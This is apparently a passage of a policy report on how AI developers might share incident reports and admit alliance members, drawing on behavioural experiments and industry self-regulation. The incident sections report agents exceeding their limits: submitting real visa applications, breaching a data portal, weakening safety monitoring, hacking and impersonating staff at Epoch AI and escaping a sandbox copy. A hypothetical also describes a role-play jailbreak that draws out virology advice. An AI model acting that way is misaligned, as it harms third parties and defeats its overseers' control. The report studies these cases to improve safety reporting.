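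FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, works in the opposite direction. Outside researchers and users report a flaw once, and the system sends the report to every developer the flaw affects. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a centre for this, because a flaw in one model often exists in similar models. The team tested its ideas with hundreds of volunteers who attacked models at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the system is still a working demo and delivers reports to only a few organisations. It could become a free source of warnings for small developers about their own models, though it wouldn't help them fix the flaws.

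In October 2026, the US government opened a voluntary channel for developers to report to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its guidance covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and gets past its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. It also covers near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Hoefer describes what looks like a clear example, which Anthropic had just disclosed. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to practise on a copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a US State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August.

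But days before the guidance appeared, the White House's AI task force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Developers might reasonably wonder how long near-miss reports will stay voluntary, or who else in the government will read them. The FAA had a similar problem in 1975.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | What a small developer in trouble would lack |
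|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members of the exchange | Analysts under independent governance | Legal protection, and help before a release |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six members | The other members | Access |
| FLARE-AI (demo) | Outside researchers and users | Developers that the flaw affects | Help with repairs |
| US federal channel | Developers | Three federal agencies | A recipient outside the government |

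Laws that require reports won't fill these gaps. California, New York and Illinois have laws that cover serious safety incidents, and OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* supports basing a national standard on them. But officials in California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. LawAI also doubts that the state laws cover an agent incident with little financial damage and no injuries. GovAI recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well, and trialling safe harbours for those that report early and candidly.

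There is a case for keeping reports of serious harm separate from reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, describes separate roles for mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A legal duty to report suits serious harm, which is hard to hide. Outsiders may never learn of a near miss, so a developer can usually avoid reporting it.

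### What public disclosure supplies

OpenAI has published more about its own agents' misbehaviour than most companies would. In September 2026 it introduced a framework for reporting such cases and published six new ones, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. These accounts are useful to developers without access to a private channel. A firm that reads how an agent escaped its test environment can check whether its own agents could do the same.

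But a company that publishes reports of its own incidents also decides when to publish them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Information Age, reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The people responsible for the portal needed to know in June, however frank the eventual account. A confidential channel could have helped by getting a warning to the portal's owner at once and leaving the public account until later.

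Published accounts can also leave out what other engineers most need. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News. Another lab might have seen the same behavior and found the cause. Engineers at the two companies could privately compare detailed records that neither would publish for fear of revealing too much about its models and security.

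Small organisations sometimes publish candid accounts too. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task in October and told them never to give up. The agents searched for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they twice got back to the real one. Both organisations published reports, and Trajectory's described a lapse in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

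Neely thinks each side was open partly because it knew the other would publish. That pressure disappears when the only witnesses work for the company at fault, as is usual with near misses and with problems in models that nobody outside the company has used.

### A small developer asks for help

A hypothetical company with 40 employees, two of whom work on safety, plans to release an AI assistant for laboratory scientists in 12 days. The model refuses direct questions about growing a dangerous virus, but it gives detailed advice when one of the safety researchers poses as a technician whose experiment has failed. Nobody at the company knows enough virology to judge whether the advice would work.

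SAFE would not help here, because the model hasn't broken into anything. Suppose instead that an alliance runs a help channel through a neutral host, and that the company signed the standard contract months ago. The researcher can then call without having to negotiate anything.

| Day | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher calls the host | One case officer learns the company's name, the subject and the release date |
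| 1 | The host proposes two virologists, and the company rejects one who advises a rival | The other virologist learns the company's name |
| 2–4 | The virologist studies 20 of the model's answers on the company's own computers | She sees the answers but takes no copies, and the case officer gets only a rating of how serious the problem is |
| 5 | The company postpones the release by two weeks | Customers learn that testing needs more time |
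| 6 | The host warns developers whose models may have the same flaw | They learn what kind of question to test, but not where the warning came from |
| 7–20 | An engineer on the host's staff helps the company build a filter, and the virologist tests it | The engineer learns how the product works and promises in writing not to work for a rival for a year |
| 26 | The company releases the model | Customers get the safer version |
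| 90 | The host circulates the lesson | Members get the test method, and the public gets general advice |

The virologist finds that 14 of the 20 answers are wrong or appear in any textbook, but the other six would save a trained person several weeks. Without her, the company would have had to risk a dangerous release or delay indefinitely, perhaps unnecessarily.

The host sends the warning on day 6, before the full lesson is ready, because models already on sale may have the same flaw. A rival might connect the warning with the company's postponed release. To reduce that risk, the host sends it to every developer with a comparable model and words it as a general request to test models with questions about failed experiments. The company can ask the host to remove identifying details, but it can't block the warning.

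Suppose the company ignores the virologist and goes ahead on day 12. If the host keeps quiet, it knowingly lets a dangerous product reach the public. If it calls the authorities without having warned developers that it might, no developer will use the channel again. The contract should contain a narrow exception to confidentiality. For example, the host could inform a named government body if two experts see a serious danger to life and the developer refuses to delay. Some developers won't call because of this. NASA's system has exceptions too, and pilots use it anyway, perhaps because they know in advance what the exceptions are.

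The contract should also make clear that asking for help doesn't replace any report that the law requires.

### How to tell that the channel is failing

A channel that receives no reports may be failing, though its host might take the silence as good news. If 20 developers each have only two near misses a year and report a quarter of them, the host should expect about five reports every six months, and the chance of receiving none is below 1 per cent. Six months without a report would therefore almost certainly mean that developers don't know about the channel, don't trust it or aren't noticing their near misses. The host can ask them which it is. It can also ask a leading lab to be the first to report an embarrassing case of its own, which would show smaller firms that reporting does the sender no harm.

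Trivial reports are harder to recognise, because they make the channel look busy. A developer might report 30 harmless software faults a year so that it can tell a regulator how much it shares. The host could track how many reports lead to a change in a test or a safeguard. When an incident becomes public, the host could also check whether the developer had already reported it in confidence. If ten incidents reach the newspapers in a year and developers had reported none of them through the channel, they are keeping the important cases to themselves.

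A leak can end a channel faster than anything else, because even one may stop developers from calling. The host can limit the damage by storing names separately from case files and destroying the names once a case closes. It can also word a sensitive warning slightly differently for each recipient, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its recipient. If a leak happens, the host should tell the developer before a journalist does and explain to the other members how it happened, even if the host was at fault.

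## Admitting new members step by step

Some developers that have used the alliance's confidential help channel as non-members could join later, and the founders have to decide when. In stepwise entry, the alliance admits developers one or a few at a time, or gives each of them more rights and duties in stages. The main argument for stepwise entry is that an alliance that grows slowly can reach a size and depth it could not have started with.

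The earlier trust calculation shows how this could work. Five developers that trust one another at 0.9 only just clear the threshold of 0.6 for an agreement that a single breach would ruin, so they can admit a sixth only if they trust it at more than 0.91. Suppose a year without a breach raises their trust in one another to 0.95. The chance that all four partners keep their word rises to 0.815, and the five can admit a newcomer they trust at only 0.74. They still couldn't admit two such newcomers at once, because the chance that all six partners keep their word would be only 0.45.

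The newcomer must also be willing to join, which requires it to trust each of the five founders at about 0.90. It has not spent a year dealing with them, so their good record will do little to attract it unless it can see that record.

### Groups that grew from two to twelve

The economist Roberto Weber tested this idea with a minimum-effort game in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006). Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7 and earns 20 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the group's lowest choice, minus 10 cents for each point of the player's own choice. Each player earns 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

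Nobody gains by choosing a lower number than the others, so this is a trust dilemma with seven levels of cooperation. It resembles an agreement among developers to protect a shared secret, where the secret is only as safe as the most careless developer keeps it.

Large groups do very badly at this game. In earlier experiments, 86 per cent of pairs had settled on 7 by the fifth round, but only 18 per cent of groups of three had. In every group of eight or more, at least one player was choosing 1. Weber also found that the lowest number fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve students each.

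Another twelve groups started with two players, who played alone for five or six rounds. The other ten players then joined, almost always one at a time, on a timetable that everyone had seen at the start. In nine of these groups, the people waiting to join sat in the same room and saw the lowest number from each round. In the other three, they waited elsewhere and knew nothing about the earlier rounds when they joined.

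The nine groups with informed newcomers all grew to twelve members. At that size, the lowest number was 7 in three groups, 5, 4 and 3 in one group each, and 1 in the other three. In the groups that started with twelve members, the lowest number was never 7 in any round. In the three groups with uninformed newcomers, it had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Growing slowly therefore helped only when newcomers could see how the group had behaved, and even then it failed in a third of the groups.

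The contrast looks stronger than the statistical evidence for it, because Weber had few groups to compare. When he counted each group as one observation, the difference between the nine groups and the five that started large was only marginally significant. One of the successful groups also reached twelve members at 4 but soon dropped to 1.

The lowest number fell 34 times, and 24 of those drops came in a round with a new member. In one group it fell by one at each entry for a while, and the players then came to expect this and lowered their own choices in advance. Members of an alliance could likewise lower their standards in advance if they assumed that standards slip whenever somebody joins.

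In a follow-up, Weber let one person in each of four groups decide how fast to grow. All four let people in too quickly, and the lowest number dropped. Two of them went back to a small group, grew it more slowly, and reached twelve members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7. An alliance's organiser may easily make the same mistake and would find it harder to start again, because developers that have joined will not want to leave and wait to be readmitted.

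### Newcomers from less careful groups

Weber's newcomers hadn't played the game before they joined, but an outside developer may have spent years among companies that test very little. Salmon and Weber studied this harder case in *Maintaining Efficiency while Integrating Entrants from Lower Performing Groups* (2017). They created one group that cooperated well and one that cooperated badly, then let people move from the bad group to the good one. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining efficiency while integrating entrants from lower-performing environments* (2011), compared free movement with a limit of one newcomer per round and with an entry exam.

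The good group could not keep up its performance when anyone could join. Either restriction protected it, and the earlier version found no further benefit from using both. The restrictions improved the newcomers' behaviour, but they did more to keep the existing members cooperating, presumably because those members were less afraid that the newcomers would let them down. An alliance that sets an entry test should therefore let its members see how candidates did, because even a test that selects the right candidates might leave members nervous if they don't hear the results.

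In both experiments, people did best by matching one another's effort. Ranehill, Schneider and Weber (2014), in *Growing Groups, Cooperation, and the Rate of Entry*, added a temptation to free ride. They had 252 students in Zurich play in sets of six. Each student received 20 units per round and could keep them or pay some into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied and shared equally among the group. The multiplier rose from 1.3 in a group of two to 2 in a group of six, so larger groups could earn more. But a player always earned most in a round by paying in nothing.

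The two students who had paid in most in the first round formed one group and the other four formed another. After several more rounds, the four began joining the two, all at once in some sets and one every second round in others. Cooperation broke down almost immediately when all four arrived together, but lasted much longer when they came one by one. Both the original pair and the newcomers paid in more when growth was slow. This suggests that slow growth can help even if AI developers face something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

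In a third version, the members of the cooperative group voted on how many people to let in. They kept cooperation high, but they stopped admitting people too early and earned about as little on average as the groups that had grown all at once. The newest members opposed further entry most strongly. The Frontier Model Forum's membership has also not changed since Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, though its entry rules may explain that just as well. An organiser could prevent members from closing entry too early by writing the entry conditions into the founding agreement and letting neutral staff decide whether a candidate meets them.

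Later research gives mixed support for growth in general. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players of a game like Weber's could leave their groups or merge them. Large groups that cooperated well emerged in most of the communities studied. Small groups seem to have set a norm of giving full effort and not panicking at an occasional dip, and eventually to have won over doubtful players.

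Otten, Frey and colleagues (2022), in *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game*, analysed an online game with about 135,000 players, whose groups changed membership about 234,000 times. These changes were associated with less cooperation. They may not have caused all of the decline, because people may also leave groups where cooperation is already failing. But the finding is a reason to expect even a well-chosen new member to unsettle an alliance for a while.

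### Whom to admit first

An alliance that admits members one at a time has to choose an order. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, noted that researchers had studied why countries want international organisations much more than how those organisations choose and admit members. They argued that an organisation may achieve deeper cooperation if it starts with the countries keenest to cooperate and admits the others in order of willingness, because reluctant countries help to write the first rules if nearly everyone is included from the start.

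A made-up example with nine developers shows how much depends on the voting rules. The developers prefer safety standards of 9, 8, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1, where higher numbers are stricter. If all nine start the alliance together and decide by majority, they settle on the middle preference, 4, because five of them would vote against anything higher.

Now suppose the three most willing developers start the alliance and set the standard at 8. The other six join one at a time, from most to least willing, and the members vote again after each one joins.

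| Members | Newcomer prefers | Members wanting less than 8 | Standard under simple majority | Standard if lowering it takes two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

With simple majority voting, the order of entry doesn't affect the final standard. The standard drops to 5 when the seventh developer joins and to 4 when the ninth does, the same as if they had all started together. The founders only have a higher standard until the others join.

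If lowering the standard takes two thirds of the votes, it stays at 8 until the ninth developer joins. Six of the nine then want a lower standard, which is exactly two thirds. If they vote on lowering it one point at a time, they stop at 5, because only five of the nine want to go below that.

The founders could prevent even this drop by requiring seven votes out of nine, or by admitting the ninth developer as a non-voting member. They might not need to do either, because a developer that has hired auditors and built a testing team has less to gain from lower standards than it had before it joined. If one of the six has come to accept a standard of 8 by the time the ninth joins, only five will want a lower one and the standard will stay at 8. Slow growth gives developers more time to change their minds.

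AI changes so fast that a test that was demanding in 2026 may be useless by 2028, and a rule that makes every change difficult would keep that test in force. An alliance could instead let a simple majority raise a standard or replace an outdated test, and require two thirds only to weaken a standard or test. Members will sometimes disagree about whether a proposal weakens one, so the agreement should specify who decides.

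### Why a reluctant developer would join

A developer that would like a standard of 2 might still join an alliance that demands 8 if membership brings a benefit it can't get outside, and if that benefit grows as others join. For example, a safety certificate is worth more when most large customers recognise it, and a larger alliance can warn its members about more attacks.

Suppose a developer that joins loses 1 unit of value for each point by which the standard is stricter than it prefers, and gains 1.1 units for each existing member. The fourth developer prefers a strictness of 5, so it loses 3 units by accepting the standard of 8 and gains 3.3. The fifth loses 4 and gains 4.4, and the pattern continues to the ninth, which loses 7 and gains 8.8. Each developer joins willingly when its turn comes, and nobody has to lower the standard to attract it.

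If the founders had approached the most reluctant developer first, that developer would have refused, because it would have had to give up 7 for a benefit of 3.3. The order matters here because each developer that joins makes membership more attractive to the next. But one refusal can stop the process. If the fourth developer stays out, the fifth would have to give up 4 for a benefit of 3.3, so it would stay out too.

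These numbers leave out free riding, which also becomes more attractive as the alliance grows. Certificates and warnings might not outweigh its appeal, especially for developers that sell mainly to customers who don't ask about safety.

The cost of meeting the standard may also fall over time. The founders have to invent their tests and train their auditors, but a developer that joins three years later can use what they built. A developer that joins late may have seemed opposed to high standards when it just couldn't afford to meet them.

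### How the European Union and a counter-terrorism forum admit members

The European Union is the best-known organisation that became larger and more demanding. Six countries founded its predecessor in the 1950s, and it now has 27 members. Over the same period it moved from a coal and steel market to a single market for nearly everything and a common currency, which some members have not adopted.

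A country that wants to join the EU must have stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the ability to apply EU law. The negotiations divide that law into about 35 chapters, on subjects from food safety to the courts. A candidate can negotiate over when it will apply a rule but has very little say in whether it will. Every existing member has to agree at each important stage. Candidates receive money and advice to prepare. Some restrictions can continue after entry. When ten countries joined in 2004, the older members could restrict the arrival of workers from most of them for up to seven years.

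The prospect of EU membership gave governments a strong reason to reform, and most of the countries that joined in 2004 had rewritten much of their law within about a decade. The incentive is weaker when candidates stop believing they will get in. Turkey applied in 1987 and began negotiations in 2005, but the talks stalled in 2018. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and later changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, but Bulgaria then blocked its talks over history and language. An alliance of AI developers would risk the same loss of confidence if each member could veto a candidate, since some members would be judging a competitor.

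The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is closer to an AI alliance because its members are competing technology companies. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 to keep terrorists from using their services. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that each platform can recognise material another has already found. The forum has since grown to around thirty companies.

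To join the GIFCT, a platform must ban terrorist activity in its terms of service, be able to receive and act on reports of it, publish regular reports on what it removes, and commit to respecting human rights. Small platforms often can't meet these conditions at first, so the GIFCT sends them to Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that started as a United Nations initiative. Its staff, who don't work for the platforms' competitors, help them write policies and prepare their first public report before they become members.

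Mentoring helps developers that want to be careful but don't know how, which probably describes many small AI companies. It does little for a company that understands the requirements but doesn't want to meet them. The EU's method can influence a reluctant candidate because membership is worth so much. An AI alliance has far less to offer, so it would probably do better to copy the GIFCT's mentoring and keep its entry conditions few enough for a small firm to meet within a year.

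### A ladder for AI developers

An alliance could combine these ideas by admitting new members in four stages. The tests and periods in the table are suggestions, and an alliance might reasonably choose others.

| Rung | Test for entry | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Names one person responsible for safety | Sees draft rules, comments on them, and receives general lessons | Answers a short yearly survey on its safety practices |
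| Help-channel user | Signs the neutral host's standard contract | Gets confidential expert help | Lets the host circulate lessons without its name |
| Research partner | Files usable incident reports for six months and completes one joint test | Uses members' test suites and takes part in experiments | Reports near misses and shares results, including bad ones |
| Full member | Spends a year as a partner, passes an outside audit, and has a procedure that can delay a release | Votes, receives details of threats, and uses the certificate | Meets the same core standards as the founders and repeats the audit every two years |

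Higher membership levels have stricter tests because they carry more sensitive rights. A dishonest observer can do hardly any damage because it sees only drafts and general lessons, while a dishonest full member could misuse details of threats or vote to weaken the rules. Urgent warnings about a dangerous flaw should still go to every affected developer, whatever its level.

The 40-person company with the laboratory assistant, from the example of the help channel, could start as an observer by signing the host's contract. After the virologist has helped it, its researchers turn their discovery about failed experiments into a test that other developers can use. That work and six months of incident reports qualify it as a research partner. It may then decide that an outside audit costs too much and remain a research partner. The alliance should accept this, since a developer that reports its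 near misses is useful even if it has no vote.

The alliance must not use what happened in the help channel to decide whether to promote a candidate. If asking for help could count against a candidate, the developers with the worst problems would be the least likely to ask. The host should therefore tell the alliance nothing about a candidate's requests, even when they reflect well on the candidate. The test for research partners must be based on work the alliance can see for itself.

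A proposal for a charity that would pool safety research also has four tiers, but it sorts members mainly by what they contribute. Leading developers would supply substantial original research and get the widest access. Smaller companies would supply less research and get less access, and universities would contribute theory and expertise. Governments and the public would get edited summaries. Members could move between tiers according to the volume and value of the research they share. They could also hold back their own work for 6 to 18 months before sharing it widely.

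That design makes it difficult to free ride on other members' research, and the period of exclusive use could attract companies that would otherwise share nothing. But it also rewards large research departments. A careless company could reach the top tier by publishing a great deal, and a firm with two safety researchers might never reach it even if it handled every incident well. This may not matter much to the charity, whose purpose is to share research. An alliance that wants its members to be careful should judge them on their conduct and help small firms with the work.

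### Candidates who behave well until they are admitted

A developer can behave well until it gains full membership and then relax. Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof studied this problem in an experiment with 444 participants (*Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion*, 2015). Each of the six workers in a team chose an effort level from 1 to 9, and the lowest level set the team's output, up to a maximum of 7. In some teams, the manager could replace up to three workers in any round, at a cost to the manager. In others, the manager could not replace anyone. In the rest, workers were on probation for five rounds and then had a permanent place.

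In the second half of the experiment, average effort was 7.0 when managers could always replace workers and 3.0 when they never could. With probation it was 3.7, which was not significantly higher than with no threat of replacement. Workers cut their effort by an average of 1.1 points in the first round after their place became permanent. In a version where luck affected the results managers saw, workers cut it by 1.8 points.

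The managers tended to give permanent places to workers who had made more effort than average, so poor selection alone does not explain why effort later fell. Workers also did not gain by dragging the team's output down, because they lost twice as much from each point of lost output as they gained from each point of effort saved. Many had probably worked harder than they expected their colleagues to, in order to keep their place, and then reduced their effort to the level they expected from the others. A good candidate can therefore become a mediocre member without intending to deceive anyone.

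An alliance can reduce this problem by making full membership temporary. In the ladder above, a member that fails its audit after two years could return to being a research partner. Other members would find this easier to vote for than expulsion because it is less drastic. The founders' membership should be temporary too, because if only newcomers have to prove themselves every two years, they will conclude that the standards are mainly for them.

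Repeated audits can still miss a dishonest developer. It can prepare if it knows when the auditors are coming, or it can hold off on cheating until it has passed, just as it can in a low-stakes trial.

### How fast to grow

If a core group of three admits one developer every six months, it needs three years to reach nine members. A newcomer needs at least 18 months to go from the research partner's test to full membership. The rounds in the experiments took minutes, so we can't infer from them how many months an AI alliance should wait between admissions. They do suggest that it should wait for something to happen before admitting the next member. Weber thought that letting a group grow only once it meets certain conditions might work better than his fixed timetable.

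An alliance could, for example, admit the next developer once the newest member has filed two sets of usable reports and no existing member has reduced its reporting. The second condition matters because in the experiments existing members also cooperated less when the group grew too fast. The alliance should publish such conditions in advance, so that members can't invent new ones to keep out a competitor.

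A fast-growing developer may become dangerous before it has completed every step of admission. If its models become as capable as the members' models, the alliance could let it take the audit immediately instead of waiting out the year. This would shorten the trial, but a trial is of little use if the candidate catches up with the leading labs before it ends.

The experiments also leave out resentment. Weber paid waiting participants a fixed amount and told them when their turn would come. They had no competitors among the members and could not start their own group. An outside developer, however, may lose customers to certified members while it waits, and it can join a rival body such as the Open Secure AI Alliance, which takes almost anyone. Some developers might join both. Others might come to see the stricter alliance as a club of wealthy competitors and refuse to join when invited.

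A firm date or a clear list of conditions would probably help a candidate more than friendly words. If an alliance turns a candidate down, it should tell the candidate which condition it missed and when it can reapply. The alliance could also let the candidate appeal to someone who doesn't work for a member.

Rules that the founders write alone can be unintentionally unfair. An audit that occupies ten people for three months is a minor expense for Google, but it would take up a quarter of the staff of a 40-person firm. The founders may not notice, because none of them is that small. If observers can comment on drafts, and the alliance has to answer each serious objection in writing, it will find some of these problems before they deter firms from joining. The alliance could also agree to review the practical details of each rule, such as forms, costs and deadlines, whenever its membership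 doubles. This would give newcomers a say in how to carry out a rule without reopening how strict it should be.

### When to admit a reluctant developer early

Admitting developers in order of willingness leaves the most reluctant until last, though their care may matter most. Suppose the developer that prefers a standard of 1 also has the most capable model. The other eight could form an alliance and keep a high standard for years without affecting the greatest danger, which comes from that model.

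The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is starting without Meta and faces a version of this problem. If Meta's models catch up, the three founders will have to persuade it to accept rules it didn't help write, when it needs the founders less.

Early inclusion has other advantages. Developers that help to write a rule usually understand it better and find it harder to call unfair. Working with careful colleagues may also improve a company's habits, though the experiments suggest that the company can instead make its colleagues less careful. An outside developer can also have an accident before the alliance considers it ready to join.

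Delaying admission makes most sense when one careless or dishonest member could ruin the agreement, or when an admission would be hard to undo. It makes little sense for low-stakes issues such as a shared vocabulary, or for a help channel, because newcomers would go without help while they waited. An alliance can therefore open the lower levels of membership to everyone at once and make new members wait only for votes, details of threats and agreements such as a pause.

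The alliance could offer a reluctant frontier developer a narrow agreement on one matter, such as warning members when one of its models escapes a test environment, without giving it a vote on anything else. The developer might accept because it would get the same warnings in return. If it refuses even that, a slower admission process won't bring it in, and the members have to decide how cautious they can be while it stays outside.

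## Checking that members keep their word

Tests before entry show how a developer behaves while it still wants to be admitted. After a developer joins, the alliance needs other ways to check that it keeps the rules. Three founders that deal with one another every week will probably notice if one of them stops doing its share, but nobody can watch twenty members that closely. A larger alliance is also better known, so it attracts developers that want to use its name without doing the work.

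A good reputation matters most in an industry that people distrust. Jennifer Nash studied the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations had imposed them only in industries that seemed unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The AI industry probably seems that way now.

### Why careless developers want to join

Say membership is worth 4 to a developer because customers assume that members are careful, and keeping the rules costs 3. A member that keeps them gains 1, and a member that ignores them gains 4 if nobody finds out. If a check exposes the cheat with probability *q*, and exposure costs it the 4 plus another 2 in lost business, ignoring the rules is worth 4 − 6*q*. Keeping them pays better when

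4 − 6*q* < 1, that is, when *q* > 0.5.

If a member caught breaking its word loses only the value of the name, the check has to succeed more than three times in four. No check is good enough if the member loses nothing.

Careless members also make the name worth less to everyone, since customers can't tell members apart. If a quarter of the members ignore the rules and the name loses a quarter of its value, falling from 4 to 3, careful members no longer gain anything by belonging.

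### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. US polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

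The code contained over 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to follow the code.

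King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business. Between 130 and 160 of the firms belonged to the programme, and they owned about a third of the plants.

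Firms with dirtier plants than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members kept cutting at roughly their old pace while other firms sped up.

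The members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more accurately. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to join, so carelessness was not the only reason companies joined. King and Lenox found no sign that clean firms were leaving, although the arithmetic above implies that they would, so a group can apparently keep its members for years after its name stops meaning much.

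They suspected that the programme was weak partly because it protected the industry's reputation rather than a resource such as a stock of fish. Fishermen who overfish have less to catch, but a trade association can improve its members' reputation through advertising while they go on polluting. An AI alliance could also advertise instead of improving its members' conduct, so an organiser should be wary if the alliance spends more on publicity than on checks.

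Later research suggests that such a code can work better against some dangers than others. In two papers published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised pollution at members' plants by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, but made accidents about two thirds less likely. Companies may have used the programme's advice mainly where it saved them money, since an explosion wrecks the owner's plant while pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

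The pollution estimate covers the years up to 2001, before the industry brought in outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry had by then replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described as remarkable the programme's development, with its "mandatory compliance and auditing features". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his research with helping the programme to fulfil its promise. These accounts describe the programme's rules rather than its members' emissions, and an audit can confirm that a company has a proper management system without showing that its plants are cleaner.

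### How nuclear operators review one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident, checks its members much more closely. About every two years, a team visits each plant for around two weeks. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who watch people at work and know which shortcuts to look for. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the chief executives of all the operators, but doesn't publish them.

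An embarrassed chief executive has other reasons to act. The operators' joint insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown.

The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' fear that an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. INPO's effect is hard to separate from that of the government, which also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident. But the contrast with Responsible Care suggests that reviews work better when someone can act on the results.

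Copying INPO would be difficult for AI developers, because most of the electricity companies had protected territories and could let a colleague from another company look around without helping a rival. Like those companies, AI developers fear one another's accidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that one company's lapse, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, spurred the White House task force's first "action". But AI developers lack an insurer or regulator with similar power. Large customers could supply some of that power by refusing to buy from a developer that has failed a review.

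### What became of the promises of 2023 and 2024

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations, but no one had the job of checking whether they complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They looked for evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

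The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed last, scored 13. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models' trained parameters, and the average score was 17 per cent. Some may have had good defences that they didn't disclose, and others hardly developed models at all. But eight also scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Such a reward works only if people know about it, so these companies probably didn't offer one.

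The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 per cent against 41 for the other ten companies. King and Lenox found the reverse among chemical firms. Companies earned credit for sharing information on risks simply by belonging to the forum, but that indicator accounts for only 3 points of the 34-point gap. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, but it is just as likely that the richest developers, with the largest safety teams, founded or joined it and would have scored well anyway.

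Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, and that companies report after six months what they have done. They also want companies to state what they changed because of the commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework was to describe what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

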